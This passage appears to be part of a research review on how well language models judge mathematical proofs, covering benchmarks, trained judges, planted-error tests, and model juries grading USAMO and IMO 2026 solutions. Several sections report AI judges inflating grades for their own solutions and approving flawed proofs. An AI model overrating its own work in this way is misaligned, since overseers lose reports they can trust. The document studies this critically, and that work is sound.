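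An author can avoid an error without being able to detect it, because an author can keep to steps they know how to justify, while a judge has to follow someone else's argument. In the example of the curve, an author could prove directly that every closed curve of length L and area A satisfies L² ≥ 4πA, with equality for the circle, without assuming that a shortest curve exists. An author who always argued this way would never make that fatal assumption, but might still overlook it in another proof, especially since the conclusion is true and every calculation supports it.

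Mathematical knowledge can even make a model a worse judge. A strong model can often fill in a missing argument, and Naik and colleagues found that judges sometimes did so and then passed the proof. The counts for GPT-5.5-xhigh fit this explanation. Only two of its 94 failed proofs on ProverBench had structural errors as their main fault, yet as a judge it accepted 25 proofs with such errors. The comparison is loose because the 25 came from a larger set of proofs by several models.

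*Variation in Verification* (2025) found a stronger link between solving and judging. With problems of all difficulties taken together, models that solved more problems also had higher balanced accuracy as judges, but on hard problems better solvers were barely better judges. The 31 doctoral problems were hard for every model tested, so the weak correlation between solving and balanced F1 is consistent with that result.

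*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning to solve problems makes a model a better judge of proofs. It used copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, because comparing different models can't isolate the effect of that training. One copy was trained on 19,200 problems, with rewards for correct final answers, and another was trained to judge proofs. To make the second copy's training data, a larger model wrote each proof step in both prose and Lean, and the result of Lean's check on the formal step became the label for the prose step.

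On the olympiad proofs of IMO-GradingBench, the untrained model scored 53.8% in balanced accuracy, little better than guessing. The copy that practised solving scored 52.4%, and the copy that practised judging scored 66.4%. Practice at solving also did not improve judging on the other four benchmarks in the study. But the practice problems had final answers, and practice at writing full proofs might help more. The result also comes from a single small model.

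### A judge trained on the experts' annotations

Kong and colleagues needed a reliable judge to grade the proofs in ProverBench, so they trained one from Intern-S2. The experts annotated more proofs, bringing the training set to about 2,000 examples. Because the researchers again chose proofs on which a judge's verdicts had varied, most of these were invalid, and a judge trained on them alone would learn to reject too many proofs.

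AdvancedMathBench corrected the imbalance between valid and invalid proofs by repairing invalid ones. The models that had written the proofs revised them using the experts' suggestions, and strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the results. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed and became examples of valid proofs. No expert certified them, so some may contain errors that the checking models missed.

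The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote a report on each proof, and the meta-verifier compared the report with the annotations. The reward was 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a report that found the main error but had other faults, 0.25 for a correct rejection with poor reasons, and 0 for a wrong verdict. The trained judge reads each proof eight times and applies the unanimity rule that Huang and colleagues had tested.

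The researchers added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed, and tested each version on 94 proofs from VerifierBench that they had kept out of training. The scores count only the verdicts.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2, untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained with rewards for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
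| Trained with rewards for reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| With eight unanimous readings | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9% |

Rewarding good reasons slightly improved the verdicts, mainly because the judge caught more invalid proofs. Adding the repaired proofs made the largest difference, raising the balanced F1 by 12.7 points. Before this change, the judge rejected more than 40% of the valid proofs.

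The eight readings raised the rejection rate on invalid proofs by 8 points and lowered the acceptance rate on valid ones by only 2. If each reading had independently accepted every valid proof with a probability of 81%, all eight would have accepted only about 19% of the valid proofs. They accepted 79%, so the judge must have given most valid proofs the same verdict on every reading. Its verdicts on invalid proofs evidently varied more, which is why repeated reading helped.

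The final judge scored 82.1 against 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh, but on only 94 proofs. If about half of them are valid, each of the judge's two rates has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The judge had also learned from these experts' annotations which omissions they tolerate, while GPT-5.5-xhigh had only a general prompt, so some of the judge's lead may come from knowing the experts' standard and not from understanding the mathematics better. Kong and colleagues say that the judge generalises to unseen proofs, but not that it would do as well on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The trained judge from the Open Proof Corpus lost most of its advantage when it moved from olympiad proofs to Putnam problems.

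### Other proofs and newer models

The error rates in VerifierBench apply only to proofs that Intern-S2 judged inconsistently. This selection removes obviously invalid proofs that almost any judge would reject, which raises judges' error rates relative to ordinary proofs. But it may also have removed invalid proofs that Intern-S2 accepted every time, and these could be harder for other judges too. The net effect on any particular model is therefore hard to predict.

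The ProverBench scores suggest that ordinary failed proofs are much easier to judge than the 94 selected proofs, at least when weak models wrote them. The final trained judge accepted 15% of the invalid proofs among those 94. At that rate, it would have accepted about seven of gpt-oss-120b's 45 doctoral-level proofs even if all of them were invalid. It gave that model a score of only 2.2%, or one proof in 45. The judge also has a reference solution when it grades ProverBench, which may explain part of the difference.

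A small test on research-level mathematics had a better result than most of those on VerifierBench. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes 21 proofs that experts had classified as clearly valid or clearly invalid. An ordinary model judge found the errors in eight of the ten invalid ones. It struggled with proofs that presented false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous and plausible form. With only ten invalid proofs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The test also used only proofs with clear verdicts, which excludes the disputes about gaps that account for many of the errors in VerifierBench.

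Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but the results for these newer models come from other collections of proofs. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published results for four of them on IMO-GradingBench. The judges saw no reference solution, and only fully correct proofs counted as valid. Balanced accuracy was 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 81.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 80.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

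Claude Opus 5's balanced accuracy of 81.8% means that it rejected at least about 64% of the invalid proofs, with the minimum applying if it accepted every valid one. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 38% on VerifierBench. This does not prove that the newer model is a stricter or better judge, because the olympiad proofs that Opus 5 judged covered easier mathematics, were not selected to make a judge waver, and came with a different prompt.

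The same four models also judged 200 proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had labelled with Lean's help. The models labelled every step correctly in between 72% and 80% of the proofs. In one set of runs, all four disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. The models may share blind spots, but some of the labels may also be wrong. In an audit of the wider collection, Claude Opus 5 examined 60 steps labelled as containing one of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, and considered 26 of them sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of those 26 steps were correct and that their Lean versions had failed for purely formal reasons.

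## Errors planted in correct proofs: Trojan-Bench

A failed proof by a language model often has several faults, and experts have to find and weigh them before anyone can test a judge on it. Researchers can avoid some of this work by planting an error in a correct proof. They then know the flaw's location and type, and they can choose its severity. Ospanov and colleagues used this method to build Trojan-Bench, which they released in October 2026.

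### Damaging a correct proof

Trojan-Bench is built from the reference solutions and marking schemes for the six USAMO 2025 problems. Each new solution was given a random target grade, then damaged in the steps that earn the points it should lose. One problem is about sharing a ring of cupcakes among several people. The correct proof links each person to groups of neighbouring cupcakes and applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone with a different partner. One damaged version links people to single cupcakes instead. The later steps still resemble the correct proof, but they depend on the wrong links, and the experts gave the solution 0.

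The 48 finished solutions contain 71 planted errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors such as a wrong construction, 8 calculation slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Two experts graded every solution independently and then settled their differences. Their independent grades matched 58% of the time and were within a point 85% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. The location of a planted error is therefore more certain than how many points to deduct for it.

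To produce more such solutions, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6. The model receives the problem, the reference solution, the marking scheme, the points that the new solution should earn for each item, and one handmade example. It paraphrases the parts that should earn full marks and plants errors in the others. With a separate prompt, the same model then criticises the result, checking whether the errors match the intended deductions, and revises it. This repeats until the model accepts the solution twice in a row, or for at most five rounds. The process produced 200 solutions to problems from four competitions. Experts graded 50 of them, and the kappa between their grades and the intended ones was 0.78. On the USAMO 2025 problems, judges' kappa was on average 0.07 lower for the handmade solutions than for the automated ones, so the handmade errors seem somewhat harder to grade.

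### Grades with and without a reference

On the handmade solutions, no model given the reference solution and marking scheme reached a kappa of 0.70, even with a majority vote over 16 runs. Without these two aids, none exceeded 0.53. The table shows averages over single runs for eight of the models. The last column shows how far, on average, their grades with both aids were above or below the experts'.

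| Judge | Kappa with both aids | Kappa with neither | Average excess in points, with both aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | +2.9 |

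The ranking of the judges is uncertain, because 48 solutions are a small sample and a few large disagreements can change a kappa considerably. Giving one solution 7 points instead of 0 adds about 1 to the average squared error, which was only about 4 for the best judges. The solutions also come from six problems, so a judge that misunderstands one problem may misgrade about eight solutions. All six problems and their solutions had been public for months, and some models may have seen them in training. Stronger models were available by October 2026.

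The last four judges in the table did worse with more information, whereas the marking scheme in ProofBench had helped all six judges. To find out why, Ospanov and colleagues examined six cases in which the aids had raised a grade far above the experts'. In one, Kimi-K2.5 graded a solution to the cupcake problem that the experts had given 0 points. Without the aids, it listed six major faults, including the construction of the graph, and gave 0.7 points on average. With the aids, it called the construction "a viable reformulation" and gave 7 points in all 16 runs.

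With a marking scheme, a judge can simply look for each listed step. GPT-5 mini awarded the points for Hall's theorem because the damaged solution mentioned it, even after noting that the step relied on a definition the model had just rejected. Without a scheme, a judge has to grade the argument as a whole, and an early error is harder to set aside. Ospanov and colleagues attribute the problem to small models, but Kimi-K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, so size alone does not explain it. The design of the test probably contributes too. A solution made by damaging the reference keeps its outline and vocabulary, so a judge that only matches steps to the scheme will find nearly all of them.

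### Arguing for every grade

Majority voting did not help Gemini 3 Pro, which gave 38 of the 48 solutions the same grade in all 16 runs. Ospanov and colleagues therefore developed MABGrader, which makes the model consider grades it would not have chosen. In eight separate calls, one for each grade from 0 to 7, the model assumes that the grade is right and defends it as well as it can. The same model then acts as a referee and rates how fair a defence is, and the rating is converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

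The referee's ratings vary, so the more plausible defences deserve several. MABGrader chooses which to rate next with a bandit rule, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing several machines has to try each one to learn how well it pays, but should not waste many coins on the bad ones. After one rating for each grade, the rule picks the grade with the highest value of

m + c√(2 ln t / N)

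Here m is the average rating so far of the defence of that grade, N is the number of ratings it has had, t is the current round number, and c is a constant set to 0.25. The second term is larger for defences with fewer ratings. Suppose the first eight ratings are 1 for grade 2, 0.75 for grade 3 and 0.25 for the rest. The second term is the same for all eight, so the rule picks grade 2 again. If the new rating is 0.5, grade 2's average falls to 0.75, the same as grade 3's. The second term is now 0.38 for grade 2 and 0.54 for grade 3, so the rule picks grade 3 next, with a total of 1.29. The grades rated 0.25 total only 0.79. With 16 ratings, the last eight therefore go mostly to the plausible grades.

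The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 runs using the prompt from ProofGrader, the judge developed with ProofBench.

| Model | ProofGrader prompt, kappa | MABGrader, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Ospanov and colleagues report an improvement of 26.4%, which matches the average of the four relative gains, but the best judge did not improve. They chose the constant c by testing five values on the same 48 solutions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other four values gave that model a kappa between 0.61 and 0.64.

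Most of the benefit seems to come from defending every grade. When Qwen3.5-27B rated each defence five times, 40 ratings in all, its kappa was 0.56, almost the same as with 16 ratings under the bandit rule, so the rule mainly reduces the number of ratings needed. MABGrader also resolves ties in favour of the lower grade, which can change the result. One solution had an off-by-one error in the index of a sum, and all 16 of Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary runs gave it 7 points. The referee rated the defences of 7 and 5 equally, so the tie rule selected 5, the experts' grade. Choosing the lower grade suits judges that are too generous, but it could make a strict judge worse.

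MABGrader cannot be used on unsolved problems because the model needs a reference solution and a marking scheme to write and rate the defences.

### Planted errors and models' own errors

A judge that scores low on Trojan-Bench can still do well on proofs that contain models' own errors. A model's failed proof may wander, contradict itself or prove something else, whereas a proof with a planted error follows a sound plan except where someone has altered it. Ospanov and colleagues tested two Qwen models on both kinds of solution, with both aids and without extended reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B had a kappa of 0.36 on planted errors and 0.80 on ProofBench, whose solutions contain models' own errors. Qwen3.5-9B had kappas of 0.02 and 0.70. The two collections also differ in their problems and mix of grades, so the type of error may not account for the whole gap.

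Training on planted errors helped one model judge natural ones, which Ospanov and colleagues call a "functional overlap" between the two. After training on the automated solutions, Qwen3.5-9B's kappa on ProofBench rose from 0.70 to 0.79 with the aids and from 0.47 to 0.53 without them, but the larger model's kappa hardly changed. Part of the gain may come from greater strictness, because the smaller model gave 1.1 points too many on ProofBench before training and only 0.15 too many afterwards.

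### Finding the faulty step

*Hard2Verify*, the benchmark from October 2025, uses only errors that models made themselves, and judges must locate them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, and experts spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. A step counts as incorrect if it contains a mistake, lacks sufficient support or builds on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were incorrect. The table gives balanced F1 for three tasks.

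| Judge | Labelling every step | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

All five judges were better at deciding whether a solution contained an error than at finding the first one. Some were better at finding it when they labelled every step and the researchers took the first step marked incorrect. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the scores of several weaker models.

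The weak judges failed because they approved almost everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the incorrect ones. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker judge, accepted the step without comment.

The benchmark also offers evidence on whether models overlook their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been harder to spot. On most problems, each of the three models labelled a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because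 a model that approved every step would already match the share it had written correctly, and could exceed it by catching a few errors without raising many false alarms.

### Checking a proof in modules

Errors are harder to find in a long proof because the judge has to remember what earlier steps established. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, from May 2026, describes a way to reduce this burden. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary prose, then compares the rewrite with the original and corrects discrepancies. It checks each module separately, assuming that the results it cites are true. A final model call discards trivial objections and combines the rest into a verdict.

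In one olympiad solution, for example, an early result is that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign, which is false for the set {1, −2}. In the modular version, the early result appears in full beside the lemma that uses it, and the judge detected the mismatch.

A test of the method on *Hard2Verify* used GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as incorrect if any of eight runs rejected it. Reading the proof in modules and reading it whole each caught about 90% of the incorrect steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false objections per proof. It also rejected more of the flawed solutions, though its rejections were not clearly more accurate. Rewriting the proof seems to help by itself, since a model that read the whole rewritten proof at once still did better than one that read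 the original.

The gains were larger on research mathematics. In a test on 100 papers with known errors that their authors had later corrected, the modular method found more of the errors and raised fewer other objections, although both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to check 16 proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the 24 errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% for ordinary reading, a difference of about three errors. A similar share of each method's objections were right. The modular method also depends on faithful rewriting, because if the model repairs a gap while rewriting the proof, the check can't detect it.

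### Objections to sound proofs

Judges can also report errors that do not exist. This is hard to measure with prose proofs because experts may disagree about a gap. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoids this problem by using a notation for elementary logic simple enough to explain in a prompt. For example, the line `B BY mp on premise-1, A` derives B from A and a premise stating that A implies B. A program checks whether each proof is valid.

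The first test has 300 short proofs, half of them valid. Some of the errors in the invalid proofs were planted, and others were made by models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on 97% of the proofs, and GPT-5.2 on 95%. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300, including at least 141 of the 150 valid ones. Llama-3.1-405b accepted 84% of the proofs, so it accepted at least 102 of the 150 invalid ones.

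The second test has 247 valid proofs and 53 with planted errors. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 valid proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the 53 flawed proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted none. The judges also had to locate the error. GPT-5.2 rejected 91% of the flawed proofs but found the faulty step in only 64%. GPT-4.1 rejected every flawed proof but found the faulty step in only 2%.

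Some error reports contradicted themselves. In one proof, GPT-4.1 flagged a valid line, reconsidered at length, and concluded in the error-description field that the proof was correct. Stronger models applied the rules inconsistently. For example, GPT-5 flagged a step in several proofs for skipping the removal of a double negation but accepted the same shortcut in another proof.

Even leading models rejected valid arguments when proofs were longer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four of these models 50 proofs, each more than 700 lines long, nine of which contained a single planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 69%, GPT-5.2 on 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52% and GPT-5.4 on 48%. Accepting every proof would have given the right verdict on 82%. GPT-5.4 misjudged 26 proofs. Only nine of the 50 were invalid, so at least 17 of its mistakes were rejections of valid proofs.

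GPT-4.1 was too lenient on the prose proofs in *Hard2Verify*, where it accepted nearly every step, but too strict in the second logic test, where it rejected almost all of the 247 valid proofs. A judge's leniency on prose proofs therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat proofs in another form. The tests differ in notation, instructions and subject, and any of these could explain the difference.

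## Models grading their own olympiad solutions: the USAMO 2026 jury

When Petrov and colleagues had models grade USAMO solutions in 2025, o3-mini gave its own work about 22 times as many points as the human graders did. For the 2026 olympiad, researchers at the same two institutions, ETH Zurich and INSAIT, let a jury of models do most of the grading. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which presents the researchers' MathArena platform for publishing models' results in mathematics, describes the procedure and compares the models' grades with the final grades after human review. The solutions had also improved by then, from just under 5% of the points for the best model available before the 2025 olympiad to 95% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 2026.

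### How the jury worked

Each model attempted each of the six problems four times, so its 24 solutions could earn at most 168 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions, following the method of Ma and colleagues. Some schemes were so rigid that they excluded minor variations on valid approaches, and the researchers had to revise most of the schemes heavily. Even then, small flaws in the wording often misled the judges and caused many of their disagreements with the human reviewers.

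Gemini also rewrote every solution in a uniform style, using formal mathematical language and removing obvious redundancies, such as restatements of the problem, without changing the mathematics. The researchers checked by hand that it had followed its instructions reliably.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded each solution, running code when they wanted to check a calculation. If their grades were within a point, the lowest counted, because the researchers had found that model judges tend to be too generous. If the grades were further apart, each judge saw all three assessments and graded again, and the lowest revised grade counted. Because of a bug, the judges also skipped this second round when their grades differed by two points.

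Finally, people reviewed every solution using the judges' explanations. Many solutions to the two geometry problems contained pages of algebra, so for these the reviewers assumed that the three judges had between them found every relevant fault. They mainly checked whether the jury had penalised the same faults equally in different solutions. The review would therefore probably not have caught an error in a geometry proof that all three judges missed.

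### What the judges gave their own solutions

The table shows the total score of each of the three models that also served as judges, with the published percentages converted into points out of 168.

| Author of the solutions | After human review | Jury | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 161 | 161 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 125 | 124 | 144 | 135 | 125 |
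| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 78 | 111 | 99 | 79 |

Human review raised two of the jury's totals by one point each and left the third unchanged. The researchers report that the jury and the reviewers gave almost all solutions the same grade, so the small differences in the totals are probably not the result of larger changes cancelling out.

Gemini gave its own solutions 19 points too many, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own 20 too many, and GPT-5.4 gave its own one too many. Gemini raised Claude's total by even more, 32 points, so inflated marks for a model's own solutions don't by themselves show that it favoured itself.

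A lenient judge can add more points to poor solutions than to good ones, so the inflation should be compared with the number of points each model's solutions had lost. Gemini's solutions had lost 43 points and Claude's had lost 89. As a judge, Claude gave back 22% of the points its own solutions had lost and 23% of those Gemini's had lost, so it seems to have been equally lenient to both. Gemini gave back 44% of its own lost points and 36% of Claude's. At the 36% rate, it would have given its own solutions three or four fewer points, a difference of about half the value of one solution, which is too little to establish a preference.

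GPT-5.4 could not have inflated its own total by much, because its solutions lost only eight points. Its totals for Gemini and Claude match the reviewed totals exactly, which is stronger evidence of its accuracy. However, the procedure favoured agreement with the strictest judge, because the lowest grade counted, the reviewers read the judges' explanations, and they did not look for further errors on the geometry problems. Graders who had not seen the jury's work would have provided a more independent test.

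### Three explanations for a high score

A model may give its own proof a high score because the proof is good, and *Play Favorites* (2025) warns against mistaking this for bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore proposes subtracting a trusted score from the score a judge gives its own work. Subtracting the reviewed USAMO grades in this way shows that GPT-5.4 deserved almost all of the high score it gave itself.

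If a judge's score is still too high after this correction, the judge may favor its own style, or it may share the misconception that produced the error. For example, a model that wrongly assumes a group has a subgroup of every order dividing the group's order may write the false proof about groups of order 12 and then accept it as a judge. It would also accept the same false lemma in another model's proof, whereas a judge that only favors its own style might catch the lemma there but miss it in familiar wording.

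An experiment could separate these two causes by taking two invalid proofs of the same problem, one by the judge and one by another model, and rewriting each in the other's style while keeping its error. The judge would then grade all four versions. If it accepted only the two in its own style, the cause would be style. If it accepted only the two containing its own error, the cause would be a misconception. If it accepted all four, either it would be lenient or the problem would be too hard for it. Experts would have to confirm that the two errors were equally serious, and the experiment would need many such pairs.

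The USAMO jury saw only the rewritten solutions, so the inflation probably didn't come from a preference for a model's usual wording. But rewriting keeps the method and the order of the argument, which a judge might also find familiar. Gemini did the rewriting, so a preference for its own wording would have raised the grades it gave to every model's solutions, not just its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a different method to separate self-preference from poor judgment. They had a judge choose between its own inferior answer and another model's better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a third model and had the judge choose again. A judge that picks the inferior answer equally often in both cases has trouble with the question but no preference for its own work.

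The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, poor judgment accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of general requests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

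Models still preferred their own answers in some cases. On the same requests, the larger Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers only a 22.3% chance of being better, but that was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' answers. It was a better judge than the smaller model, but self-preference explained a larger share of its mistakes. The tasks included mathematics with final answers, programming, summaries and translation, but no proofs, and most of the models were old by 2026. The control also doesn't show whether the excess comes from style or from a misconception that the third model did not share.

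A marking scheme doesn't necessarily prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on HealthBench, a benchmark of health advice with a list of criteria for each answer. Google's small model Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of related models. Judges showed comparatively little bias on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Proofs may leave more room for bias, because a judge often has to decide whether a step is sufficiently justified. However, Gonzalez and colleagues found only negligible preferences for models from the judge's own developer on university proofs.

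### The gain from checking

Even an unbiased judge may be of little use for checking its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures usefulness by supposing that one model, the solver, keeps producing solutions until a judge accepts one. In the long run, the share of accepted solutions that are correct equals the judge's precision, so the researchers define

gain = judge's precision − solver's accuracy

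Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the judge accepts 36 correct and 18 wrong ones, so its precision is 67%, a gain of 27 percentage points over the solver's 40%. If the solver judges its own work and still accepts 90% of its correct solutions but also 80% of its wrong ones, it accepts 36 correct and 48 wrong ones, so its precision is 43% and the gain is only 3 points. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however good the solver is.

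The researchers tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the gain was largest when the judge came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and minimal when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from unrelated models. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

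One reason may be that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model corrects the errors it notices as it writes, the remaining errors are ones it has already missed once.

This comparison is flawed, however, because the solvers differ as well as the judges. When a strong model checks its own work, the solver is strong, but many of the unrelated models it checks are weak, so they have more room to improve and may make more obvious errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in the automatic checks used for training, cites a judge whose rejection rate on wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the solver became stronger. Self-checking may therefore do worse partly because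 any strong model's work is hard to judge. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would have to give the same wrong solutions to the model that wrote them and to an unrelated judge of equal skill.

None of the nine tasks asked for a proof. Two were mathematics problems with numerical answers, four were multiple-choice questions, and the other three were Sudoku, logic puzzles and matrix multiplication. A model judge could often solve the problem again and compare results, which doesn't work for a proof. The models were also general-purpose and, unlike DeepSeekMath-V2, had not been trained to assess their own proofs.

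*Beyond Benchmarks* includes an experiment that tested self-checking on proofs. The researchers altered 56 theorems from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. Any claimed proof had to be wrong, and a model earned full credit for saying that the statement was false or that it could not prove it. Each model could then criticise and revise its attempt up to twice.

| Model | Score without self-checking | Score with self-checking |
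|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% |

Two of the three models improved considerably, but even Gemini still lost almost two-thirds of the credit. GLM 5.1 used all three attempts on almost every problem, which suggests it kept finding fault with its proofs without concluding that the statement was false. The experiment didn't include criticism from other models, so it doesn't show whether an outside judge would have helped more.

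### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how much nine models from seven families add to one another. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Their main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one short text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

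Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel, using the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The panel counts as k votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. On the first set of 1,000 items, r was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At the same r, three judges would count as about 1.7 votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only about 2.6.

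The majority vote was right on 72.0% of these items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On two other sets of inference problems, the best single judge did better than the majority, and the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes. On a test in which judges chose the better of two responses, the panel was equivalent to 2.0.

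These numbers don't carry over directly to proofs. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the annotators didn't choose. For example, the judges chose "contradiction" too often, which may mean that they understood the word differently from the annotators. Judges of proofs could similarly agree with each other but not with experts about which gaps are acceptable, though they might agree more closely with experts about false lemmas and calculation errors. Gupta and Joshi cite the estimate of two effective votes in a general discussion of model judges, without mentioning the task it came from.

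Some evidence suggests that models share errors on proofs too. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' experiment, four recent models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of 200 proofs, although some of those labels may have been wrong. On the USAMO jury, Gemini and Claude both graded their own and each other's solutions too generously. The published totals don't show whether they overlooked the same errors, but the jury's grades were accurate largely because it also had a stricter member.

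In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, and each gives him a specific step to check. He does not treat their agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent and they may all have missed the same one.

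### The IMO 2026 panel

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model wrote four solutions to each of the six 2026 IMO problems without using tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview judged the solutions using marking schemes that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A solution counted as correct only if all three judges accepted it, and they accepted all 24.

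Human experts then graded the first solution in each problem's set. Anthropic had chosen these solutions in advance, which kept it from picking the best ones. All six earned 7 out of 7. This is good evidence that Opus 5 could solve every problem, and it also shows that the panel accepted at least six valid proofs.

The experts' grades are much weaker evidence about the other 18 solutions. If one of the four solutions to each problem, chosen at random, had been flawed, the experts would still have seen six correct solutions about 18% of the time (0.75⁶). And if all 24 were correct, a panel that accepted every solution would have produced the same result.

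The choice of judges makes this a larger concern. Two of the three were Claude models assessing another Claude model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had both graded too generously on the USAMO jury, and GPT-5.4, the strict judge on that jury, was not on this panel. Mythos Preview may have been strict enough to make up for this, but Anthropic would have needed to give the panel solutions with known errors, such as failed attempts by weaker models, to find out how often it accepted invalid proofs.

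## A model trained to check its own proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

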